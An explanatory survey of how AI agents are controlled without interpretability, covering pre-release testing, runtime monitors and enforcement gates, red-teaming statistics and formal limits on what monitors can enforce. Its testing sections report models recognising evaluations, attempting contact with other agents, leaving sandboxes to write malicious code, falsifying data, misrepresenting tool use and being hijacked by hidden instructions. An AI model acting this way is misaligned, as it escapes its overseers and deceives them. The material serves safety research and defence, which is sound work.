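# Runtime monitoring, policy enforcement and evaluation as controls for AI systems that cannot be fully explained

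## What it means to control a model without explaining it

A large language model is a computer program that uses billions of learned numbers to turn input text into output text. Companies now connect these models to email accounts, databases and payment systems, where their output can trigger actions, even though nobody can fully explain why a given model does what it does. The people who run these systems rely on controls that don't require such an explanation. They test how often a model fails, set rules that limit what it can do, and monitor it while it runs. Much of this approach comes from work on ordinary software, which is also often too complicated to check completely.

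### Why a large model is opaque

Behaviour in ordinary software traces back to instructions that a person wrote. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts language models with a food delivery app that lets customers tip the driver because a programmer added that feature. With language models, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn" (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Developers choose an architecture, training data and a learning algorithm. The algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the model's numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody designs the internal machinery that results.

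A researcher with access to the model can read any number in its computation, or change one and observe the effect, which is more than a neuroscientist can do with a brain. But it is hard to work out what the numbers mean. A single artificial neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human, so a list of active neurons explains very little. Researchers at Anthropic partly got around this with a technique that picks out combinations of neurons, and Amodei reports that they located more than 30 million recognisable concepts in one mid-sized commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. He also thinks that even a small model may hold a billion or more. If so, they had found about three per cent of the concepts at best. They had also traced only a small number of the circuits that connect the concepts.

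Full interpretability would be an account of a model's internal workings complete enough to predict its behaviour in untested situations. It would let developers do several things that tests do not. Barez and colleagues point out that tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one. Two models can also give identical answers on every test while one relies on a brittle shortcut, and developers could tell them apart before the shortcut fails only by examining the mechanism. Amodei compares the goal to an MRI scan and says developers could set bounds on the range of possible errors. They might also block jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards) systematically instead of finding each one by trial and error. Barez and colleagues report that present tools fall far short of the coverage required, and researchers disagree about how much safety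 a complete account would provide.

### An assistant with three rules

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, describes an assistant that acts for a user through two tools, one that sends an email to a given address and one that transfers a given sum to a given account. A model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools in this way is an agent. Each action it proposes, complete with its arguments, is a tool call. Ray's assistant operates under three policies:

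- It must never email personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- Its transfers to any one recipient must not exceed a fixed cap per day.
- Once the user revokes its access, it must send nothing further.

Ordinary software can check the cap exactly. Suppose the cap is 500 dollars, and the assistant has already sent 300 and then 150 to the same supplier this morning. If it proposes another 100, the software blocks the transfer because it would bring the total to 550. In general, a transfer of *v* to recipient *k* on day *w* may go ahead only if *s*(*k*, *w*) + *v* ≤ *c*, where *s*(*k*, *w*) is the sum already sent to that recipient on that day and *c* is the cap. The blocked transfer is harmless on its own, and would be allowed if it went to another supplier or were sent tomorrow. It breaks the rule because of what precedes it in the trace, the ordered record of what the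 system has done so far. Revocation is simpler to check, since the software only has to record whether it has happened.

This exactness depends on the facts reaching the software in a form it can compare. Ray assumes a trusted clock that supplies the date, and revocation needs something similar. Software can recognise a click on a settings page button, but if a user writes "please stop handling my mail" in the chat, something has to interpret the sentence.

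Only half of the rule about personal data can be checked exactly. A program can easily look up an address on a list, but deciding whether the body of an email contains personal data takes judgement. A search for tax numbers will catch a tax number but miss a line about the tenant in flat 4 who has just lost her job. Ray leaves this decision to a fallible judge, which might be a language model that reads the email and returns a score for how likely it is to contain personal data.

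The judge flags an email when the score reaches a threshold, which the operator has to choose. Take an invented case of 10,000 proposed emails to unapproved recipients, 100 of which really contain personal data. At a threshold of 0.8 the judge flags 90 of the 100 harmful emails and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its miss rate, the share of harmful cases it lets through, is then 10 per cent, and its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, is 1 per cent. At a threshold of 0.5 it might flag 97 of the harmful emails and 495 of the harmless ones, so that the miss rate falls to 3 per cent and the false-alarm rate rises to 5. For a score *x* and a threshold *θ*, the definitions are:

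- miss rate = P(*x* < *θ* | the case is harmful)
- false-alarm rate = P(*x* ≥ *θ* | the case is harmless)

The false-alarm rate is measured over harmless emails and the miss rate over harmful ones. Harmless emails are so much more common that a false-alarm rate of only 1 per cent produced 99 false alarms against 90 correct ones. Both rates also depend on the mix of cases. Ray defines them relative to a probability distribution over traces and proposed actions, so a miss rate measured on office mail may not hold in a hospital.

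### Three kinds of control

Controls differ in the uncertainty they reduce. An evaluation is a planned test that reduces uncertainty about how often something happens. A developer might give the assistant 1,000 made-up inboxes, some containing a stranger's request for a colleague's home address, and count how often it proposes the forbidden email. The result is an estimate for conditions like those of the test. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives reasons why the estimate may not carry over to real use: evaluations before release mostly take place in controlled settings, a model can respond differently to the same input on two occasions, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated.

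Enforcement prevents outcomes instead of counting them. It uses a gate, a control that allows, blocks or replaces an action before the action takes effect. If a gate with the revocation rule sits in front of the mail server, no email leaves after revocation, however often the model tries to send one. This holds even if the operator knows nothing about the model's tendencies. Operators often use an instruction in the model's prompt for the same purpose, but Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, observe that telling an agent never to send customer data without approval makes the forbidden email less likely without blocking it. Withdrawing the agent's email permission does block it, but also blocks every legitimate email.

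Monitoring reduces uncertainty about what a system is doing now. An evaluation might estimate that two in a thousand emails are forbidden, but that doesn't help much in deciding whether the email now in the queue is forbidden. A monitor is anything that observes the running system and judges whether its behaviour is acceptable. A person or a program then has to act on that judgement. Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" more broadly, for any measurement of a system after release, including field studies.

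The same check can often be used for evaluation, monitoring and enforcement. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for testing whether agents follow prescribed procedures, uses one rule language both to evaluate recorded traces and to enforce rules on live ones. Similarly, the check for the daily cap counts violations when run over test traces and raises an alert when run on live transfers. If the software holds each transfer until the check has passed, the check becomes a gate. The judge for personal data can fill the same roles, but a gate that depends on it will repeat its errors. At the threshold of 0.8, one forbidden email in ten still goes out. There are also rules that no gate can enforce, even with perfect judgement, for reasons set out in a mathematical theory.

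### Where a control can sit

A model on its own only produces text. When the assistant "transfers 100 dollars", the model has written a request in a fixed format, and other software reads the request and moves the money. Kaptein and colleagues list what usually surrounds the model in an agent: the history of earlier steps, the tools, some long-term memory and, in many cases, checks that the developer built in. The route from a request to its consequences offers five places for a control, with the effect on the world falling between the last two:

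> input → internal activations → output → tool call → (effect) → log

At the input, a control can screen the user's request and anything the agent fetches, such as a support ticket in which an attacker has hidden instructions, but nobody yet knows what the model will do with this material. As the model processes the input, it computes numbers called internal activations. An activation probe, a small classifier trained on those numbers, can return a warning score without explaining them, but customers who use a model over the internet often have no access to its activations. The output is the text the model writes, which a classifier can score before a user reads it. At the tool call, the request contains the exact recipient and amount, and the money has not yet moved, so the cap and the revocation rule belong here. A reviewer can search the log for patterns that stretch over weeks, but only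 after the actions have taken effect, when it is too late to stop an email.

Engineers cannot always choose freely among these places. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes language models for military staff work that are bought from vendors and updated on the vendors' schedule. The armed forces that use these models cannot retrain them, but they can engineer the interface between the agent and the systems it acts on, so the monitor goes there. Kaptein and colleagues also argue for keeping the check outside the agent's own process, because an agent that can write and run code could, in principle, write code that bypasses an internal check.

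### From monitoring programs to monitoring models

Programmers have long checked programs while they run, and the research field devoted to this has been called runtime verification since a workshop in 2001. In *An Overview of the Runtime Verification Tool Java PathExplorer*, Havelund and Rosu (2002) describe an early tool from NASA's Ames Research Center and call it naive to believe that anyone can detect all the errors in a program before deployment. The tool adds instructions to a compiled Java program so that it emits an event when, say, a relevant variable changes. A separate observer, which can run on another computer, receives these events and checks them against rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time such as "the server has not gone down since it last restarted". In a case study, the approach also found a deadlock, a state in which parts of a program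 wait for one another forever, in 35,000 lines of C++ code for a rover controller.

Runtime verification checks only the execution that takes place, whereas model checking, an older method unrelated to AI models, examines every possible execution of a mathematical description of a system. Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues (2018), in *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, identify this limited coverage as a drawback, but the advantage is that nobody has to build the description. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, note that the technique therefore works on black-box systems, and that a monitor kept in the finished product amounts to "testing forever". They also use three verdicts (true, false and inconclusive) so that a monitor does not have to give a definite answer when the evidence is incomplete. A trace without a violation of the revocation rule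 does not establish that the assistant obeys the rule, since the assistant may break it on the next email. For a standing prohibition of this kind, a monitor can report only a violation or an inconclusive result.

Language models fit the black-box description well. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) treats the model as an opaque component whose reasoning nobody can verify, but whose observable behaviour a monitor can still hold to a set of constraints. Turning text into events is harder than it was for Java, where a monitor can directly test whether a variable exceeds a limit. With text, a person or another program has to turn each message into a statement that is true or false before any logic applies. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes TemporalGuard, a tool that does this for conversations. It treats the conversation as a trace, maps each message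 to simple propositions and then checks rules about the past. For a rule about personal data, errors of judgement would occur when messages are mapped to propositions, and the logic that follows could not remove them.

A monitor can check only what the trace records. Havelund and Rosu's users wrote a script that determined which events a program would emit, but people who monitor agents often have to use whatever record exists. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed recorded behaviour from two agent-security benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC, through formal monitors, and found that the method's value depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rule language can express. If a log includes the name of the tool but omits the account number, a monitor cannot check the daily cap, whatever rule language it uses.

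## Testing before release and what it can bound

Suppose a developer tests the email assistant on 10,000 invented inboxes and it never proposes sending personal data to a stranger. This result makes a high failure rate implausible, but it does not prove that the rate is zero. A short calculation shows how high the rate could still be.

### What zero failures rule out

Let *p* be the chance that the assistant fails on any one test. It passes a single test with probability 1 − *p*, and if the tests are independent, it passes all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

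> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean tests | Bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
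| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The last column gives an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. The 95 per cent means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean run would occur less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this assistant's rate is below the bound, which would depend on what the developer believed beforehand.

The rule also takes for granted that the tester notices every failure. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, drop that assumption. They work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and wanted to bound kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance. They assumed that their automated audit would surface a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds, which left each with an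 error budget of 0.5 per cent instead of 5. Under those conditions the 3 in 3/*n* becomes roughly 20. Their sample of about 700,000 responses then gives a bound of 29 in a million, where the simple rule would have given 4. (A monitor's own miss rate needs the same sort of arithmetic.)

### How the two assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that they are independent of one another.

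A small change of wording can be enough to make test prompts unrepresentative of real use. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took 309 harmful requests and had another model paraphrase each one 25 times, with no attempt at trickery. One request asked the model Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. They estimated the chance of a harmful answer at about one in a million for the original wording and 19 per cent for one paraphrase. That paraphrase was the worst of the 25 and so not typical, but a test set with only the original wording would have missed it. Tests also become unrepresentative when a developer fixes the failures they caught and runs the same tests again. The fix may cover only those cases, so a clean second run doesn't bound the failure rate on new ones.

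Tests that come in clusters are not independent. If the 10,000 inboxes are really 100 scenarios with 100 runs each, and failure depends mostly on the scenario, the developer has closer to 100 independent trials. The bound is then about 3 in 100.

Agents can also make runs less independent by contacting each other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new tests for such contact, prompted in part by an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. On very hard hacking problems, 43 per cent of sampled runs from an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, included speculation about other agents and the possibility of contacting them. The share was under 4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, which arguably attempted contact in 0.2 per cent of runs. If one run can pass a shortcut to the next, failures will cluster. They also cluster after release when a user posts a working jailbreak and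 thousands of others copy it.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Most developers cannot run three million tests for every kind of failure. The rule of three also ignores how close a system came to failing each test. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of them harmfully when it produced one output per request and always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers drew 10,000 random outputs per request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

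Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to predict failures that have not yet happened. They call the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Most of the danger sits in the few queries where this is highest, and a larger deployment will include worse queries than any in the test. The problem resembles estimating a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river records, and the method comes from the same field, extreme-value statistics:

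1. Draw a test set of, say, 1,000 queries from the distribution expected in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each query, either by sampling many outputs or by reading off the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful output.
3. Convert each *p* to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which spreads out the tiny values.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*, where *S*(*ψ*) is the share of queries that score above *ψ*.
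5. Extend the line to the point where the share is 1/*n*, for a deployment of *n* queries. The score there is −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and reversing step 3 turns it back into a probability.

The straight line assumes that the largest values in big samples approach a Gumbel distribution, one of three families possible under fairly general conditions. Each tenfold increase in queries then shrinks −ln *p* by a constant factor. In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The value of −log₁₀ *p* has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. The forecast for the worst query in 10,000 is therefore 2.67, or about 1 in 460, and for the worst in 100,000 it is about 1 in 60, so a developer who had seen no failures in testing would have good reason to expect some as the number of queries grew.

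Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models and the base versions of both. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Underestimates are the more dangerous error here, and the tail method made them 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated 72 per cent of the time and had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

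Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any output that contained a telltale keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce such an output more than half the time. The experiments kept the kind of query fixed and changed only the number, and no forecast reached more than three orders of magnitude beyond its test set. Nobody has checked whether the forecasts hold for billions of queries.

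The expensive part is step 2, and Angell and colleagues made it cheaper. They alter a model's internal activations so that it misbehaves often, sample from this unsafe version, and then correct for the alteration. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times likelier under the unsafe version than under the original, it counts as one thousandth of a failure. For *k* sampled answers *x*ᵢ, the estimate is

> (1/*k*) Σ [*P*(*x*ᵢ) / *Q*(*x*ᵢ)] *h*(*x*ᵢ)

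where *P* and *Q* are the probabilities under the original and unsafe versions and *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The technique is called importance sampling. It matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. They then used 30 per cent of their paraphrased requests to predict the worst case in the other 70 per cent, with good results. The method needs access to the model's weights, though, and they tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason before answering. An agent that works through hundreds of tool calls is a much harder case.

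### Searching for failures

Red-teaming is the deliberate search for failures, by people or by other models. A red-teamer tries a prompt, sees how it fails, changes it and tries again. If the 400th attempt gets the assistant to leak an address, the rate of 1 in 400 reflects the red-teamer's persistence and skill, and can't be used to estimate how often the assistant will leak addresses to ordinary users, because the prompts weren't sampled from ordinary use.

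Jones and colleagues note that a search for failures may find ones too rare to matter in practice, and may miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. Comparisons between models can also mislead. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks written to defeat its earlier models. Those models did worse than Astra, as expected, because the attacks were designed for them. OpenAI generated half of the prompts with an attacker it had kept out of Astra's training, which helps with a separate concern that Astra had learned the attacks.

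Developers still need to search for weaknesses, because attackers do too. A motivated attacker may find in an afternoon a weakness that ordinary users would hit once in ten million conversations. Tests against such attackers should therefore measure how often attacks succeed for a given amount of effort. On 1,810 attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan, which use hidden instructions to try to hijack an agent, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds was 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are for a chosen set of attacks, and a cleverer attacker could succeed more often.

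### When the model recognises the test

Sampling and searching both rely on a model behaving the same under test as it does in use. This may not hold if the model has evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that it is being tested. More tests do not help, because even three million clean runs bound such a model's failure rate only under test conditions, and it could behave quite differently elsewhere.

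Current models are good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model did best. The study asked for this distinction, however, and a model that can make it when asked may not raise the matter unprompted.

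A second measure is how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites roughly 9 per cent of transcripts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation. In one set of tests on GPT-6 Astra, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such mentions in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. Training seems to raise the rate. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, reports a rise from 2 to 20.6 per cent between early and late versions of a model in a single training run. These counts probably understate awareness, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic reports that awareness in its Mythos 5 model is "not always verbalized".

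It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews mixed evidence. In some experiments, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly. In another, with openly available reasoning models, the effect on answers was small at most. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

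Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises with internet access apparently left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs, in some cases by writing malicious code for someone else's software project. Its reasoning often included the possibility that the environment was simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the test overstates the danger. The institute could not yet tell whether this was the case, and noted that other models had wrongly called parts of their surroundings simulated before real incidents.

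This uncertainty already limits the conclusions that testers will draw. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one of Apollo's tests, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo judged that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, given the evaluation awareness it had measured and the three days it had for testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model for the same reason.

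### Tests built from real traffic

Developers can test a model on real conversations instead of inventing tests. In a method they call deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues take conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders count each kind of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast how often it will occur after release. The same graders later run on live conversations, so anyone with the data can check the forecast. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results.

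OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across several releases. It also compares the simulation with OpenAI's usual test set of difficult prompts, taken only from real conversations where earlier models had done badly. Among kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by at least half, the simulation got the direction of change right in 12 of 13 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. Prompts selected this way can't show how often a model produces such content in real use. For example, they produced no extremist content from any of the models, while the real rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies between two releases and later fell again.

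The method was only about as accurate overall as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it, because many rates had hardly changed. It also badly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software around the model. They estimate that the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold without these differences, so better engineering may fix much of the problem.

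In early results on evaluation awareness, GPT-5.2 was asked whether conversations were tests. It classified 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests, 5.1 per cent of simulated ones and at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts in every conventional test set. But this was the easiest case for simulation, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun itself. Li and colleagues found that conversations keep traces of the model that wrote them, and that these traces still affected how test-like a conversation looked after the researchers had regenerated its last nine messages. A new model that continues an old model's conversation might notice the mismatch.

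Simulation is harder for agents because their actions depend on files, websites and accounts that change, and giving an untested model access to the live versions is unsafe. OpenAI instead has a second language model generate the tools' responses. When this second model could draw on a copy of the original code and a record of past tool responses, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated coding session for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The figure for GPT-6 Astra was 42.6 per cent.

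OpenAI ran Astra through simulations of 54,218 past tasks from its own staff. Astra drew 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original sessions. The original sessions came from a mix of models, so the comparison with them is rough. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but excluding those tasks cannot remove cases where a model recognised the simulation without mentioning it.

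Outsiders can't easily repeat any of this because the conversations are private. When Williams and colleagues substituted a public collection called WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Even with the private data, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, each kind of failure could still occur five times a day in a million daily messages. For rarer behaviour, OpenAI still relies on red-teaming and tests aimed at particular dangers.

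## Which rules a runtime gate can enforce

A gate can block even a failure too rare to show up in tests, as long as a rule forbids it. Some rules have a logical form that a gate can enforce without exception, but others have a form that no gate can enforce, however good its software.

### What a gate has to know

A gate's decision depends on the actions that have already taken effect and the one the agent now proposes, not on the model's weights, training or motives. Ray can therefore prove guarantees that hold for any sequence of proposals, including one from an agent that changes tactics each time the gate blocks it. *Agenra* (2026), a rule language with a formally verified monitor, is also designed to block forbidden calls even when an agent proposes them deliberately.

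The gate has no information about what the agent will do next, however, so the trace so far has to supply the grounds for every block. It always does when the policy is a safety property, which means that every violation becomes final at some definite point. The part of the trace up to that point is a bad prefix, and nothing that follows can make it acceptable. Under the revocation rule, "user revokes access, assistant sends email" is a bad prefix, because no later action unsends the email. In symbols, let *P* be the set of acceptable endless traces and *x*₁…*x*ₙ the first *n* actions of a trace *x*. Then *P* is a safety property if

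> for every *x* not in *P* there is an *n* such that no continuation of *x*₁…*x*ₙ is in *P*

The rule "every payment is eventually confirmed", by contrast, has no bad prefixes. If the assistant pays a supplier and a month goes by without a confirmation, it has not yet broken the rule, because the confirmation could still come the next day. The same is true after a year. Computer scientists call this kind of rule a liveness property, which requires something good to happen eventually.

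### Monitors that can only stop a program

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate the program when it is about to break a policy. He showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A monitor of this kind has to judge each run by itself, because it has no access to the other runs the program might have produced. It cannot let the program pass through an unacceptable state that later steps might repair, because the program might stop there. And if it rejects a run, it has to do so after a finite number of steps. Any policy that fits these three conditions is a safety property.

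The condition about single runs excludes some rules about secrecy. Suppose the assistant's emails must reveal nothing about a salary file. Even an email that says "the office closes at four on Friday" leaks information if the assistant would have written "five" had the salaries been different. The trace does not record what the assistant would have written in that case. An operator can enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example of a ban on sending messages after reading a file. This prevents the leak but also blocks every harmless email the assistant would have sent after opening the file.

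Schneider describes the monitors as security automata. An automaton has a current state and, for each state, a list of the steps it permits and the state each step leads to. The ban on messages after a file read needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". The automaton starts in the first, moves to the second when the program reads a file, and from there permits everything except sending messages.

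For the daily cap on transfers, the state is a number, the total that the assistant has already sent to a given recipient that day. With a cap of 500, four proposals to the same supplier would go as follows:

| Proposed transfer | Stored total | Total if allowed | Verdict | New stored total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 200 | allow | 200 |
| 250 | 200 | 450 | allow | 450 |
| 100 | 450 | 550 | block | 450 |
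| 50 | 450 | 500 | allow | 500 |

The stored total stays at 450 after the block because no money has moved. An automaton that added the blocked 100 anyway would then block the transfer of 50, which the rule permits. Each day has its own total, so nothing needs resetting at midnight.

Schneider's monitor would have terminated the assistant at the third proposal, whereas Ray's gate blocks the transfer and lets the assistant continue. Schneider also considered monitors that can do either, and found that they can enforce only the same policies as monitors that always terminate. He showed that monitors running side by side enforce all their policies at once, so an operator can write the cap and the revocation rule separately and add a third rule later without changing either.

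A monitor still cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that limits how many seconds anyone waits for a resource. This is a safety property because a violation occurs at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot prevent the violation because it cannot stop time. If the limit is set in program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before it exceeds the limit. Similarly, a gate cannot ensure that the assistant confirms each payment within an hour, but once the assistant has taken ten actions since the payment, the gate can refuse everything except the confirmation until it is sent.

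### Monitors that can hold actions back

Real monitors often do more than stop a program. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) defines a monitor, called an edit automaton, that can also suppress an action or insert one of its own. The paper uses the example of a market in which anyone who takes apples has to pay for them. When a customer takes three apples, a monitor that can only halt the program must either allow the action, and risk the customer never paying, or halt the program, and risk interrupting an honest purchase. An edit automaton can suppress the action until the customer pays, then let the taking and the payment through together.

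The same technique works for any rule about traces that eventually end. The automaton suppresses everything until the trace so far is acceptable, then releases what it has held. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), by the same researchers, extends the analysis to programs that may run forever. For these programs, edit automata can enforce a class of rules called infinite renewal properties. An endless trace obeys such a property exactly when the trace so far is acceptable at infinitely many points. The class includes all safety properties and the rule about confirming payments, which an edit automaton enforces by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives.

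All of this depends on the monitor being able to hold an action while the program continues as if the action had happened. In the 2003 paper, Ligatti and colleagues also considered monitors that work in lockstep, so that each acceptable action has to go through before the program produces the next. They recommend this model for interactive programs, where an action often has to return a value before the program can continue. In lockstep, being able to suppress and insert actions adds no enforcement power, and edit automata enforce exactly the safety properties. That result assumes that the program might attempt any sequence of actions. A monitor can enforce more if an earlier analysis has ruled out some sequences, but nobody can supply such an analysis for a large language model.

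Agents usually need the result of one tool call to choose the next. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) repeats an example from Ligatti and colleagues in which a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the program to receive a reply, and then decide that the email should not be sent. The paper sorts actions by how much control a monitor has over them. For instance, a monitor can prevent an email but not write one on the program's behalf, and it can add a delay but not remove one.

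A monitor can hold back file changes more easily than emails. *Kairos* (2026), a security system for agents, can write an agent's file changes to a copy that only the agent can see, and its monitor decides later whether to apply them to the real files. If the monitor refuses, it has to tell the agent, which would otherwise continue as if the change had happened. *Tether* (2026), a monitor for agents that work in a terminal, also holds back network requests. It applies file changes and forwards requests only if the policy permits every action so far, and otherwise discards them. Holding actions back gives a monitor some of the power of an edit automaton, but it doesn't work when an agent needs a bank's answer before it can take its next step.

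### Agents whose actions cannot be undone

Ray's theorem concerns gates that have to decide on each action before it takes effect and cannot reverse it afterwards. It starts from two requirements:

- Soundness: whatever the agent proposes, the actions that take effect obey the policy.
- Transparency: if the agent's proposals obey the policy, the gate allows each of them, unchanged, as it arrives.

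Soundness and transparency are each easy to meet alone. A gate that blocks every payment is sound for the confirmation rule, and a gate that allows everything is transparent. Ray proves that a gate can meet both only if the policy is a safety property and a program can always decide whether a finite trace has a bad prefix. The theorem does not cover policies that no trace satisfies.

One direction of the proof shows how to build the gate. If a program can recognise bad prefixes, the gate runs it on the trace plus the proposed action and blocks exactly those actions that would complete a bad prefix. The gate is sound because the resulting trace never contains a bad prefix. It is also transparent, because an agent that obeys the policy never proposes such an action and so is never blocked. The automaton for the daily cap is built this way.

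The confirmation rule shows why the other direction holds. Suppose one agent proposes a payment, then a confirmation, and then only emails. It obeys the rule, so a transparent gate has to allow the payment. A second agent proposes the same payment, followed by emails forever and no confirmation. When this agent proposes the payment, the gate has the same information as it had for the first agent, so it has to allow this payment too. The gate can't later recall the payment or make the second agent confirm it, so soundness fails.

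The general proof repeats this step without end. If a policy is not a safety property, some endless trace breaks it even though every finite beginning of that trace could still have continued acceptably. Suppose an agent proposes the actions of this trace one at a time. At each step, the history and the proposed action match those of some agent that obeys the policy, so a transparent gate must allow the action, and it ends up allowing the whole trace. Ray shows that neither random choice nor the power to substitute one action for another enlarges the class of policies a gate can enforce.

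Ray's formal definition of soundness is too weak for the proof. It requires only that the trace contain no bad prefix. The confirmation rule has no bad prefixes, so a gate that allows everything would count as sound for it. The argument works with the definition given above, which requires the whole trace to obey the policy.

An operator who wants payments confirmed can often find a safety property that works nearly as well. Schneider's example from online commerce is that once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except provide the service. The seller can still stop altogether and provide nothing, and no monitor can prevent that. For the email assistant, the operator could instead require the user to confirm each payment before it goes out. A payment without an earlier confirmation is then a bad prefix, and a gate can block it.

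### Checking the rules themselves

An operator with several hundred rules would like software to find mistakes in them before they go into use. The most basic check is whether a rule set forbids anything at all. For example, a rule meant to stop large refunds might contain a mistake that makes its condition impossible to meet, so it would let every refund through without warning.

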